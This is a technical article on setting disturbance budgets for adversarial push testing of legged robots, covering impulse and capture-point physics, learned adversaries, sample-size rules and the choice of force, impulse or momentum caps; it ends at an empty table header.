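# Defining plausible disturbance budgets for adversarial testing of legged robots

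## Pushes, falls and the search for a failure

The common kinds of legged robot are quadrupeds, which have four legs, and humanoids, which have two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. Legged robots can climb stairs and cross rubble, but they can also fall over. Falls damage robots and can injure people nearby, so developers want to know what it takes to cause one.

In an adversarial test, a search procedure called the adversary tries out disturbances (pushes, slips, uneven ground, sensor errors, faulty parts) and looks for those that make the robot fall. The outcome depends heavily on the disturbance budget, the set of disturbances the adversary may use.

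### Staying upright

A humanoid folds at the knees and hips when its motors are off. Even with stiff joints it would topple easily, because it has a high centre of mass above a narrow support polygon (Liu, 2026, *RecoverFormer*). The support polygon is the patch of ground that the feet enclose, and a robot at rest can stand only while its centre of mass is above that patch. Walking makes balance harder, since every step takes a foot off the ground and lets the body tip towards the next foothold. The robot therefore has to correct its balance many times a second.

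The software that makes these corrections is the controller, today often a trained neural network. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of simulated robots and tasks, has a typical design. The network reads the direction of gravity relative to the body, the velocity of the trunk, the angle and speed of every joint, its own previous output and the walking command from the user. It returns a target angle for each joint. A simpler routine then converts each target into a torque τ:

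τ = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

This works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, with a damper to stop it from bouncing. The constant k_p sets the stiffness of the spring, and k_d sets the strength of the damper. The network has no direct reading of a push, so it can react only once the trunk has started to move or the joints have started to give way. On the real robots it runs 50 times a second, so a push that lasts a tenth of a second is over after about five updates.

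In the plain sense, a robot falls when any part of it other than its feet touches the ground. Simulation studies often use other criteria that are easier to compute, and these differ between studies. Liu requires the robot to stay within 45° of tilt and return to stable standing within ten seconds. In *MuJoCo Playground*, the ordinary walking tasks end early only if the robot turns upside down. A robot that drops to one knee and gets up again has fallen in the plain sense but may pass both tests, so fall rates from two studies may not measure the same thing.

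### What a push does to the robot

A push is a force F that acts for a time t. By Newton's second law the force equals mass times acceleration, and acceleration is the change of velocity Δv divided by the time it takes. Multiplying both sides by t gives the impulse J:

J = F × t = m × Δv

Impulse is measured in newton-seconds (N·s). If the force varies during the push, the area under the force-time curve replaces F × t, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

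Liu's test robot is a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.27 m tall with a mass of 35 kg. One of the test pushes applies 150 N, about the weight of a 15 kg suitcase, for 0.1 s. The impulse is 150 × 0.1 = 15 N·s, and dividing by 35 kg gives a velocity change of 0.43 m/s, perhaps a third of a normal walking pace. This calculation ignores anything the feet do during the push, which is reasonable for a push this short but less so for one that lasts a second.

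Whether 0.43 m/s is a large disturbance depends on how quickly the robot tips. The usual model is an inverted pendulum, with all the mass at one point, at a constant height h, on top of a weightless leg that pivots where the foot presses on the ground. If the mass is at position x and the pivot at p, gravity accelerates the mass away from the pivot at (g/h) × (x − p), where g is 9.81 m/s². This acceleration increases as the robot leans further. The quantity ω = √(g/h) determines how quickly the lean grows, and it is larger for shorter robots, so they tip over faster.

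For a robot moving at velocity v there is exactly one spot where the pivot would bring it to rest. This is the capture point, ξ:

ξ = x + v / ω

Differentiating ξ and substituting the pendulum's acceleration shows that the capture point moves at ω × (ξ − p), while the mass moves at ω × (ξ − x). If the robot puts its pivot on the capture point, so that p = ξ, the capture point stops moving and the mass slows to a halt above it. If the pivot is anywhere else, the capture point accelerates away from it.

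Suppose that the centre of mass of the 35 kg robot is 0.7 m up, a little over half its height. Then ω is 3.74 per second, and a push of 0.43 m/s to a robot standing still puts the capture point 0.11 m ahead of the spot below its centre of mass. (The body also travels about 2 cm during the push itself, so the capture point ends up nearly 14 cm from where the robot's centre of mass began.)

How the robot can recover depends on where the capture point lies, and *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) sets out the cases. If the capture point is inside the support polygon, the robot can recover without a step, for example by pressing harder on its toes to move the pivot where it is needed. If the capture point is outside, the robot has to step, or at least swing its hips or arms for extra braking. If the leg cannot reach far enough, one step will not stop the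 robot, but several may, each taking off some of the speed. Missura, Bennewitz and Behnke (2020), in *Capture Steps*, built a walking controller around such steps, and they stress timing as well as placement. In the pendulum model, the distance between the capture point and the pivot under the standing foot roughly triples during a leg swing of 0.3 s, so a late step has to be a long one.

The formula for ξ does not include mass, so two robots of the same height that receive the same Δv have their capture points equally far away, even if one weighs 35 kg and the other 70 kg. The heavier robot needs twice the impulse to reach that Δv. This is why Δv is the first number to ask for when someone reports that a robot survived a push of so many newtons.

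Learned controllers behave roughly as the pendulum model predicts. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) pushed a simulated Unitree H1-2 humanoid with increasing force. It absorbed 50–100 N with its ankles, used its hips at 100–200 N, stepped at 200–300 N and braced with its hands above that. In Liu's simulations, the G1 recovered from all pushes at 100 N, 85% at 150 N and 68% at 300 N. At 300 N, Δv is 0.86 m/s and the capture point is 23 cm out.

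The model treats the robot as a point mass, so it leaves out the trunk's rotation. Poddar and colleagues found that pushes high on the body led to fewer recoveries than pushes low down, which Δv alone would not predict.

### Random pushes in training

Most learned controllers are trained with pushes before anyone tests them. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) made this fast by running thousands of simulated robots at once on a single graphics processor. The quadruped ANYmal learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in twenty. A robot gains points for following the commanded velocity and loses points for jerky motion and for knocking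 its knees. It starts again when its trunk hits the ground.

Every ten seconds the simulator also gives each robot a random shove, changing the trunk's velocity by up to 1 m/s forwards or backwards and up to 1 m/s sideways. Rudin and colleagues added the shoves to teach a more stable stance. *mjlab*, a newer training framework (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), still includes external pushes in its loop. The robot acts, the physics advances, and the program checks for falls, assigns the reward, resets the fallen robots and applies any push that is due.

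Unlike a push from a hand, these pushes have no point of contact and no duration. The documentation of Isaac Lab, a widely used simulator framework, describes a standard function that sets the velocity of the robot's body to a random value. To get a force, one has to calculate the impulse, J = m × Δv, and divide it by a chosen duration. *Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain* (2026) converts a training push of 0.5 m/s into a constant force over ten control steps in this way. For the 35 kg humanoid and a push of 0.1 s, 0.5 m/s corresponds to 175 N and 1 m/s to 350 N.

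The code that Rudin and colleagues released, legged_gym, has many descendants, and *Isaac Lab* (2025) extends the recipe to 11 robots. The defaults have stayed in a narrow band:

- LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py*, the settings file of one descendant, has a push every 15 s of up to 1 m/s in the horizontal plane. With the default 4,096 robots, that comes to some 270 pushes per simulated second.
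- Unitree's own training code, according to a Japanese guide to it, *環境設定パラメータ(velocity_env_cfg.py)*, has a push every 5 to 10 s of up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis. An attempt ends when the trunk touches something or tilts by more than 0.8 radians, about 46°.

Other recent work is no rougher. The training settings in *LocoWM* (2026) allow 0.5 m/s forwards and backwards and 0.3 m/s sideways.

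These numbers seem to be chosen more to make training go well than to estimate what a robot will meet in use. LeggedGym-Ex's *Domain Randomization Tuning Guide* recommends starting at 0.5 m/s and working up to 1.5 m/s as the controller improves, because too much randomness too early stops it from learning. The guide labels 1 m/s a "moderate perturbation" but cites no measured push. Its approach is reasonable for choosing training settings, but the values are poor evidence of how hard people bump into robots.

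### Letting a search choose the push

The same random pushes can serve as a test if we apply, say, a thousand of them and count the falls. But the pushes don't depend on what the robot is doing. A robot with the wrong foot in the air may fall from a push that it would withstand half a second later. A random push seldom lands at such a moment, and several in a row are far less likely to do so.

An adversarial test replaces the draw with a search that learns from its failures. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, ran the two side by side. They took a controller trained with Rudin and colleagues' open-source code, had the simulated ANYmal walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s, and allowed pushes on the trunk of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests came first:

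- a constant push of random strength and direction
- random pushes that change every two seconds
- pushes at full strength in random directions, on the same schedule
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 s

In 1,000 trials, none of the four made the robot fall. The adversary, which had the same limits on force, made it fall every time.

That adversary was a second neural network, also trained by reinforcement learning. It received the same readings as the controller and chose a new force at every control step. It lost reward for every step the robot stayed up and gained reward for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its joints. When Shi and colleagues instead gave the adversary the reverse of the controller's own reward, it learned to make the robot follow its commanded speed less closely but never knocked it over.

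Differences in total impulse probably explain part of the gap between 0% and 100%. An impact of 100 N for 0.2 s delivers 20 N·s, while the adversary could push continuously and deliver several times that. But the robot withstood the constant push, which was also continuous, so most of the adversary's advantage seems to come from choosing the direction and timing of its pushes.

People are not very good at making a legged robot fall. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics a joystick, the same 100 N of force and five minutes each, and also let them interfere with the robot's sideways and turning commands. Three volunteers made it fall, in average times of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to five decisions a second, and denied the joint readings that the volunteers also lacked, took 1.4 seconds.

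Training with random pushes does not remove the vulnerability either. Another controller, trained against random forces of up to 100 N, withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but a learned adversary limited to the same 100 N still made it fall.

In a further experiment in the same work, Shi and colleagues first let the adversary push towards one side only, and it defeated the controller. They retrained the controller against those attacks, then trained a new adversary that could push towards either side. It defeated the retrained controller too, favouring the side that the first adversary could not use. The retraining had helped only against the pushes available to the first adversary. Shi and colleagues based the adversary's limits on their experience with robots in the field, and someone with different experience could have set different limits and reported a different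 controller as safe.

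## What a disturbance budget is, and when it is too strong or too weak

A limit such as "pushes of up to 100 N" does not specify how long each push lasts, how many pushes there are, or what the robot is doing when the first one arrives. Two laboratories could therefore both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same controller.

Defining the budget over whole sequences of disturbances avoids this problem. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary that picks a disturbance for every moment of a test, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_T). The simulator turns this sequence into a sequence of robot states, and the adversary wins if one of those states is a failure. In the survey, the adversary may choose any sequence, though each has a probability p(x) of occurring in real use. A disturbance budget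 limits the adversary to a set X of allowed sequences. It must come with the set S₀ of states the robot may start from and the task the robot is doing. A controller withstands the budget if no combination of a start in S₀ and a sequence in X ends in a fall.

*On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete example of a disturbance budget. A simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot without arms, has to walk forward at 0.4 m/s. It may start at any speed from −0.2 to 0.8 m/s, while slowing down, holding steady or speeding up. The tester picks one horizontal force on the trunk, in whole newtons, of up to 40 N forwards or backwards and up to 20 N to either side. The force acts for one second in every two until ten seconds have passed.

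That makes 81 × 41 = 3,321 allowed sequences. If the tester could pick a new force for each of the five pushes, there would be 3,321⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, with the same caps in newtons.

Some adversaries have no hard limit on the number of attacks. *Keep on Going* (2025), which attacks a humanoid's sensor readings and motor commands, starts with bounds on the size of each error and a cap on the number of attacks. The paper uses "attack budget" only for the cap. The method then replaces the cap with a soft penalty on attacking, and a higher penalty corresponds to a lower cap. This is convenient for training, but testers can't know the budget in advance, so they have to record which attacks the adversary actually used.

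### What the budget is not

A training range differs from a test budget, even when both are in newtons. In *ADAPT*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 controller with forces of up to 40 N on the trunk. They deliberately tested it at up to 60 N to see how it coped with unfamiliar forces, which is a harder test than staying inside the training range.

Search effort is also separate from the budget. An adversary with ten times the computing time is more likely to find the pushes that cause a fall, but it still has the same pushes to choose from. If a short search finds no fall, the controller may be good or the search may be poor. When Shi and colleagues' random pushes failed to make the ANYmal fall, the reason was the poor search.

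The robustness margin is a property of the controller. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, measured it for four G1 controllers in simulation. They abruptly changed the robot's velocity in four directions, by 1.5 to 4.5 m/s in steps of 0.5, and recorded the largest impulse at which each controller still recovered in more than 80% of trials. The thresholds ranged from 49.5 to 115.5 N·s. Testers should set the budget before they know the margin, because a developer who knows it can find a reason to set the cap just below it.

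The last related concept is the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which the maker expects the machine to be safe. This domain can be narrower than the disturbance budget. For example, a maker may intend a robot for use on dry warehouse floors around adult workers, but a tester may still include a wet patch or a shove from a visitor because both will happen.

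### Two errors, and two aims

Suppose three controllers, A, B and C, run on the same robot. For each of 100 starting states, an adversary looks for a push that causes a fall. The results below are invented.

| Largest push allowed | Falls with A | Falls with B | Falls with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N·s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 N·s | 70 | 30 | 5 |
| 80 N·s | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For picking the best of the three controllers, 20 N·s is the right budget, because 5 N·s is too weak and 80 N·s too strong to tell them apart. But the table doesn't show what disturbances the robot will meet in use. If people will give the robot shoves of 80 N·s, the bottom row is the right test and all three controllers have failed it. If the robot never meets anything above 5 N·s, all three are good enough and the differences in the middle row don't matter much.

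A disturbance budget is too strong when it includes disturbances the robot won't meet in use, and too weak when it leaves out some that it will. Identical results across a series of tests are a reason to suspect one of these errors, but they don't prove either.

A budget can also be so strong that the result depends only on the hardware. In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) balanced a 1 kg mass on a one-metre rod with a motor limited to 1 N·m. Once the rod leans by about 6°, the torque from gravity exceeds the motor's limit. All three of their controllers failed after a shove that started the mass moving at 0.9 m/s, and no controller could have kept the rod up with that motor.

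Lee and colleagues give a real example of the middle row. Under a 99 N·s push, which changes velocity by 3 m/s, their four controllers recovered in 5.5%, 14.1%, 73.4% and 91.4% of trials. (They also give 99 N·s as the third controller's 80% threshold, which does not fit its 73.4% success rate at that push. The two figures may come from separate runs.) Judging by the thresholds, all four recover more than 80% of the time at 49.5 N·s, so a benchmark designer would have good reason to prefer the larger push.

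A 99 N·s push is very large, though. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* quotes 26.5 N·s for a straight punch by an Olympic boxer, a little over a quarter as much. A budget for a robot that works in an office corridor would probably be well below 99 N·s, and all four controllers might then pass.

The problem is worse if the controllers' ranking changes with the size of the push. Suppose controller D recovers from every push up to 30 N·s and from none at 99 N·s, while controller E recovers from half of the pushes at 99 N·s but falls in 2% of those at 20 N·s. A test at 99 N·s would rank E far above D. But in a corridor where people bump into the robot at 20 N·s several times a day, E would fall every week or two and D would stay up.

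The two aims also conflict over hazards that defeat every controller. If every controller fails when a foot lands on ice, the ice doesn't help rank them, so a benchmark could drop it, but a safety test has to keep it. For adversarial testing before deployment, covering the hazards seems the better aim, and any ranking should come from fall rates at several disturbance sizes within that range.

Even a well-chosen budget can give the wrong ranking by chance. Capito and colleagues pushed a simulated planar biped called Rabbit under two controllers, and repeated a standard sampling test 35 times on each. Most results showed that the learned controller was riskier. But of the 1,225 possible pairings of one result from each controller, 35 (about 3%) gave the opposite ranking, so a laboratory that ran each test once could have ranked them wrongly. They propose fixing the number of runs in advance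 and rounding the result to a grid that all laboratories share. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) relaxes this by letting laboratories follow different procedures as long as each reaches a specified accuracy.

### When one test is harsher than another

Two budgets are easy to compare if one contains the other. The larger budget allows every attack the smaller one does, so a controller that withstands the larger withstands both. In most pairs, though, each budget allows attacks that the other doesn't. One may allow harder pushes from behind and the other harder pushes from the side.

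Weng and colleagues argue that a robot that is safe under the harsher of two tests should also be safe under the milder one. Ranking tests by how many failures they cause, a common shortcut, does not guarantee this. They showed this with a simulated car that could change lanes, tested against several ways of driving the car in front. A neural network trained to provoke collisions caused one in 41% of runs, and a rule-based manoeuvre modelled on existing test standards did so in 16%. Yet about 7% of the starting states were safe against the network and unsafe against the rule-based manoeuvre. In one of these, the car controlled by the network cut in and braked too early, so the car behind had time to stop. Under the rule-based manoeuvre, the car in front waited longer and caused a crash.

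Their own definition compares sets of states. For a given robot and test, they look for a set of starting states Φ that is almost safe, meaning that it contains no failure states and at most a small share ε of the runs starting in it ever leave it. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the sets for two tests, the first test is more aggressive only if Φ₁ lies inside Φ₂ and is smaller. Any starting state that is safe under the first test is then also safe under the second, apart from the tolerance ε.

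The drawback of this comparison is that many tests cannot be ranked against each other. Each of the three harshest ways of driving in the study revealed some danger that the others did not, so none was more aggressive than another. The comparison also depends on the robots under test, and a different controller could reverse it. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because often neither of two budgets is stronger, and a single failure rate hides that.

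Force in newtons is no better as a measure of harshness, as Weng and colleagues' Cassie study shows. They tested two learned controllers, RPPO and HZDES. RPPO was weakest against forces from the rear left, especially when Cassie walked slowly or backwards, while HZDES was weakest against forces from a different direction. In one state, with Cassie slowing down at 0.2 m/s and no force from front or back, RPPO stayed up when pushed sideways with 20 N but fell when pushed with 10 N.

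Weng and colleagues suggest that a smaller push could do more harm because a controller may respond less stiffly to small forces than to large ones. Step timing could also play a part, since a stronger push may trigger a corrective step that a weaker one does not. Weng and colleagues call such reversals rare, and this example is one cell in a map with a spacing of 10 N. But Capito and colleagues also warn, based on earlier tests in simulation and on real robots, that the risk of a fall does not always rise with the size of the push.

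Raising a cap from 10 N to 20 N only adds attacks, because "up to 20 N" still includes 10 N, so a perfect adversary can never do worse with the higher cap. But a test that applies exactly 20 N every time would have passed RPPO in that state. One of the standard tests that Shi and colleagues ran, with every push at full strength, would also miss weaknesses that only smaller pushes expose. So would a robustness margin from a sweep that starts high. Lee and colleagues tried nothing below 1.5 m/s, so a weakness at 0.5 m/s would not show up in their thresholds. The adversary needs to have, and use, the whole range below the cap.

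A real adversary has limited time, however, and a larger set of disturbances takes longer to search. It may find fewer falls under a higher cap because it searched the wrong parts of the set. In that case, the lower count reflects the limits of the search and is not evidence about the controller.

### How many runs without a fall are enough

Suppose that a tester draws starts and forces at random from the budget and sees no falls. If the true share of runs that end in a fall were ε, the chance of getting through N independent runs without one would be (1 − ε)^N. To push this chance down to β or less, the tester needs

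N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Weng and colleagues use this rule with β = 0.0001, so that a controller with a fall rate above ε would pass by luck at most once in 10,000 attempts. The rule requires 88 runs for ε = 0.1, 917 for ε = 0.01, and 9,206 for ε = 0.001. At ten seconds per run, 9,206 runs take nearly 26 hours of walking. In their procedure for mapping a safe set, the program responds to any fall by removing the unsafe states from the set and restarting the count at zero.

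The same rule allows two tests to be compared with fewer runs. Once the safe states under one set of forces are known, the tester can start runs from those states under the other set and see whether the robot stays safe. For two overlapping sets of forces on Cassie, this took 9,206 runs, compared with 18,482 to map the second safe set from scratch. The first set of forces turned out to be at least as aggressive as the second. In this case, the failure rates were consistent with that result, at 17% for the first set and 10% for the second.

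The rule is attractive because the number of runs it requires does not depend on how many joints the robot has or how many kinds of push the budget contains. But it limits only the share of random runs that end in a fall. With ε = 0.001 and Cassie always starting in the same state, three of the 3,321 allowed forces could topple it every time without breaking the limit, and an adversary needs only one of them. By the same rule, 1,000 random runs without a fall, as with the ANYmal, put the fall rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The fall rate under those random pushes was presumably that low, but the adversary still succeeded every time.

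The draws also have to be independent and come from one fixed distribution. An adversary that steers towards weak spots violates both conditions, so tests in which it finds no fall cannot go into the formula. There is also no agreed distribution to draw from. Capito and colleagues found no standard for legged robots that provides one, and used their own truncated normal distribution.

### Is there a best order to search in?

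If random draws miss rare falls, one would like a search that looks in the most dangerous places first. Weng and colleagues argue that no such search is best for all robots. They adapt the "no free lunch" theorems of optimisation, by which all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Their version has four premises:

1. There are finitely many states and disturbances. This is harmless, since digital instruments have finite precision.
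2. The two searches share the same starts, disturbances, definition of failure and stopping rule, and neither repeats a run. They differ only in the order in which they try things.
3. The robot is a black box, so a search learns about it only from the results of its runs.
4. Every possible behaviour is equally likely. A behaviour here is a rule f that assigns a next state to every pair of current state and disturbance.

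From these they conclude that, averaged over all behaviours, both searches are equally likely to produce any given record of results after m runs. An adversary that always starts with the hardest pushes therefore finds its first fall no sooner, on average, than one that picks at random.

The proof is by induction. If all behaviours are equally likely, then every possible outcome of the first run is equally likely, whichever run the search picks. After any number of runs, every possible outcome of the next untried run is still equally likely, so the choice of run never makes a difference.

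The proof has a gap when a run has more than one step. It treats the outcome of each run as a separate draw, but all runs share the same rule f and may pass through the same transitions. Suppose each run has two steps and every new transition has a 10% chance of ending in a fall. If a search tries two runs that start with the same state and push and differ only in the second push, it covers three different transitions, so the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If it instead tries two runs with nothing in common, it covers four transitions, and the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. (This ignores the small chance that the runs meet by coincidence.) The order therefore does matter, even when all four premises hold. The theorem holds for single-step tests, or where the outcome of every run is independent of the others, but Cassie's runs have 100 steps.

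The fourth premise is a bigger problem. Weng and colleagues present it as a formal version of the usual notion of a black box and cite Corso and colleagues, who mean only that the inner workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. Not knowing how a robot works is very different from believing that all its possible actions are equally likely.

Taken literally, the premise describes a robot that can barely walk. If one state in twenty counts as a fall and every next state is equally likely, the robot has a 5% chance of falling at every step, pushed or not, and completes a run of 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time. Any controller that developers consider ready to test has already performed far better than this. Physics also rules out most behaviours, because a 40 N push lasting a tenth of a second changes the velocity of a 30 kg robot by only about 0.13 m/s.

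The premise would also make learning from tests impossible. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general argument. If each of n inputs has k possible outcomes, there are kⁿ possible functions. After m observations, k^(n−m) of them still fit the data, and all are equally likely. A robot that fell at 18, 19, 21 and 22 N would therefore be no more likely to fall at 20 N than it was before those tests. Nobody reads test results this way, and the 10 N cells in the Cassie maps are of little use unless neighbouring forces tend to have similar effects.

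Igel and Toussaint show in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that little structure is needed to escape the No Free Lunch theorem. They start from a sharper version, which holds for a class of functions only if the class is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which input gets which output, for any function in the class, always gives another function in the class. Such classes are extremely rare. Functions from three yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output can form about 10⁷⁷ classes, and by their formula only 511 of these are closed.

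For a robot, closure would mean that if one controller falls at every whole-number force from 15 to 20 N, then for any other six forces in the full range, there must be a controller that falls at those six instead. If real controllers tend to fall at clusters of neighboring forces, and none fall at scattered ones, the theorem does not apply to them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar argument for machine learning, where the problems people care about share a great deal of structure.

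Weng and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that a true black box is rare in practice, and that their own car example is not one, because engines and traffic rules limit what a car can do. They reply that the theorem becomes more relevant as robots grow more complex, and they point to Cassie, where the best direction to search first was different for RPPO and HZDES. The Cassie result is useful, but it does not need the theorem. It shows that no single fixed order was best for both controllers, but some searches could still be much better than others on most real machines.

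The evidence favours that second possibility. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* describes a search that builds up its attacks from partial simulations and that outperformed the alternatives on a simulated car with a neural-network controller. The learned adversary against the ANYmal is another example. However, Igel and Toussaint's result guarantees only that some searches differ, not which one is better, and RPPO fell at 10 N, which is a reason not to assume that the hardest pushes should come first.

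Testers should use the same budget for every controller but run a new search on each one. Reusing the forces that toppled RPPO would be a poor test of HZDES, even though those forces are all within the budget.

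## Force, impulse or change of speed: what to limit

A budget shared by several controllers needs a unit that means the same thing for each of them, and newtons without a duration do not. In Liu's work on the G1, training pushes range from 50 to 200 N and test pushes from 50 to 300 N. Although these ranges mostly overlap, every test push delivers more impulse than any training push, because a training push lasts one control step (0.02 s) and a test push lasts 0.1 s. The strongest training push delivers 4 N·s and the weakest test push 5 N·s.

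### Five quantities to cap

| Cap on | Unit | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | N | how long the push lasts |
| Impulse | N·s | how fast it arrives, and the robot's mass |
| Striker's momentum before contact | kg·m/s | how much of it the robot takes up |
| Velocity change Δv | m/s | how fast it arrives, and where the push lands |
| Striker's energy | joules | the momentum, unless the striker's mass is known |

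With a force cap of 100 N and no limit on duration, an adversary can deliver 2 N·s in 0.02 s or 100 N·s in 1 s. For a 35 kg robot, those impulses correspond to speed changes of 0.06 m/s and 2.9 m/s.

Peak force is an awkward limit for collisions too, because padding changes it. If the force rises and falls like half a sine wave, its peak is π/2 times the average. For an impulse of 15 N·s, the peak force is then 236 N when contact lasts 0.1 s and about 2,360 N when it lasts 0.01 s. Foam padding could therefore bring a hit under a peak-force limit while disturbing the robot's balance almost as much.

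Monteleone, Negrello and colleagues describe a pendulum rig in *A method to benchmark the balance resilience of robots* (2023). They first defined each hit by its energy and peak force, assuming that contact time was constant. In trials on a dummy, contact time changed with the energy of the hit, so the peak force changed too. They switched to energy and impulse, which they could set independently.

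Limiting impulse works well for short pushes but badly for long ones. In the pendulum model, a steady force F adds a term to the capture point's velocity, which becomes ω(ξ − p) + F/(mω). To hold the capture point still, the robot has to keep its pivot ahead of that point by F/(mω²), which equals Fh/(mg). For the 35 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.7 m, a push of 15 N for one second requires a shift of 3 cm, which fits inside a foot. A push of 150 N for 0.1 s has the same impulse of 15 N·s but would require 31 cm, which is more than the foot allows, so the capture point keeps moving away until the push ends.

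Impulse is the better measure for pushes shorter than about 1/ω, or 0.27 s for this robot, and force is better for longer ones. A budget can cap both. If short pushes are limited to 15 N·s, the matching limit for long pushes is 15 N·s × ω, or 56 N, because both then require a correction of about 11 cm. An impulse cap alone would rule out a 20 N push lasting ten seconds, which delivers 200 N·s but is probably harmless.

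Δv has the same weakness for long pushes. It is the easiest of the five to set in a simulator, but it is harder to determine on a real robot because the trunk moves before the legs do and its speed is not that of the centre of mass.

Energy is the least useful of the five quantities for balance, though it matters more for whether something breaks. A striker with momentum p and mass m has kinetic energy p²/2m, so the same momentum can come with very different energies. A 500 g ball with a momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s moves at 53 m/s and carries about 700 joules, while a 70 kg person with the same momentum moves at only 0.38 m/s and carries 5 joules.

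The push test at RoboCup, a robot football competition, shows how much the choice can matter. A pendulum strikes each robot at the height of its centre of mass, and the score depends on the pendulum's mass and how far back the referee pulls it. *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024) reports that the winning robot withstood a 5 kg pendulum pulled back 90 cm, and two pushes in a row from a 10 kg pendulum pulled back 40 cm. A long pendulum's speed at the bottom of its swing is roughly proportional to the pull-back distance, so the 5 kg pendulum had about 12% more momentum than the 10 kg one, but 2.5 times as much energy. The ranking in *RoboCup 2022 AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2023) also divides by the robot's mass, so the competition already scores something close to Δv.

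### Thirty-six hits on a humanoid

In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo, Kang and Hereid choose the remaining quantity, the striker's momentum before contact. They adopted a pneumatic impactor from injury research, where it strikes crash-test dummies and hockey helmets. Compressed air drives a 6.4 kg ram with a flat face of about 15 by 10 cm. The air pressure sets the ram's speed, with an error below 0.1 m/s between 1.5 and 4.4 m/s.

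The target was Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, walking on the spot. The ram hit it from the front, 99.2 cm above the floor, with foam on both surfaces to protect the robot's camera. A loose line from an overhead rail caught the robot before it reached the ground. Falls were identified from the operator's judgement and the motion data.

Digit ran three controllers:

- TM, which plans steps from a simplified model of the robot
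- TL, which uses a learned planner on top of similar low-level control
- AR, an earlier version of the manufacturer's own controller

The testers raised the air pressure step by step and stopped after two falls in a row, which gave 13 hits for TM, 9 for TL and 14 for AR. TM performed best, withstanding 26.4 kg·m/s at a ram speed of 4.12 m/s.

We chose to limit momentum because the ram's momentum before contact does not depend on how the robot responds. The force does, because it depends on how quickly the ram slows down, and the ram slowed faster against AR than against TM, especially in the harder hits. Suppose one controller stops a ram carrying 26.4 kg·m/s in 25 milliseconds and another takes 50. The average forces are 1,056 N and 528 N. Under an 800 N cap, the tester would have to slow the ram for the first controller only, so the stiffer robot would get an easier test.

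This is a good argument for setting the load by momentum, but the robot's share of that momentum still varies. If a striker of mass m_s and speed v hits a robot of mass m_r that is at rest and free to move, the impulse is

J = (1 + e) × m_s × m_r / (m_s + m_r) × v

where e is 0 if the two move on together and 1 if they bounce apart without loss. For a 6.4 kg ram and a robot of, say, 45 kg, the impulse is between 0.88 and 1.75 times the ram's momentum. Joints that give way lower it further. On their dummy, Monteleone and colleagues measured impulses that averaged 0.59 of the value they had calculated for a rigid collision that stops the pendulum dead.

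The practical answer is to set the momentum and also record the impulse. Monteleone and colleagues measured the impulse in two ways, by adding up the force during contact and by comparing the pendulum's speed before and after. Comparing speeds was more reliable because it is hard to say exactly when contact ends. The Digit experiments recorded the ram's speed after impact, so the same calculation should be possible there.

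As in the Cassie simulations, harder hits did not always do more harm. AR fell after a hit at 3.89 m/s but recovered from one at 4.23 m/s, which carried 2.2 kg·m/s more momentum. TL recovered at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s, but that gap is far smaller than the ram's error, so the two hits were effectively equal. The AR pair is stronger evidence because its gap is more than three times the error.

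The AR results in the Digit study are not fully consistent. The text adds a third hit at 4.26 m/s and reports two falls among the three hits, neither at the highest speed. But if the robot recovered at 4.23 m/s, it must have fallen after the faster hit, at 4.26 m/s. That recovery also means AR once survived 27.1 kg·m/s, more than the figure for TM, so "best" can't mean the hardest single hit that a controller survived.

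These results do not show that a harder hit is safer for a robot in the same state. The researchers deliberately did not control when in Digit's step the ram struck, because they thought it unfair to fix the phase. A foot in the wrong place during the 3.89 m/s hit could explain the AR pair. The results do show that one hit at each speed is very little evidence of where a controller's limit is.

### Recent push tests in common units

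Four recent studies describe their pushes as impulses but mean different things by the word. Liu reports impulses in newtons. Lee and colleagues apply a "velocity impulse" in metres per second and convert it to newton-seconds. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues, 2025) gives impulse as a percentage of body weight multiplied by seconds. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (McCrory, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses newton-seconds throughout.

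| Test | Robot | Push as stated | Impulse (N·s) | Δv (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
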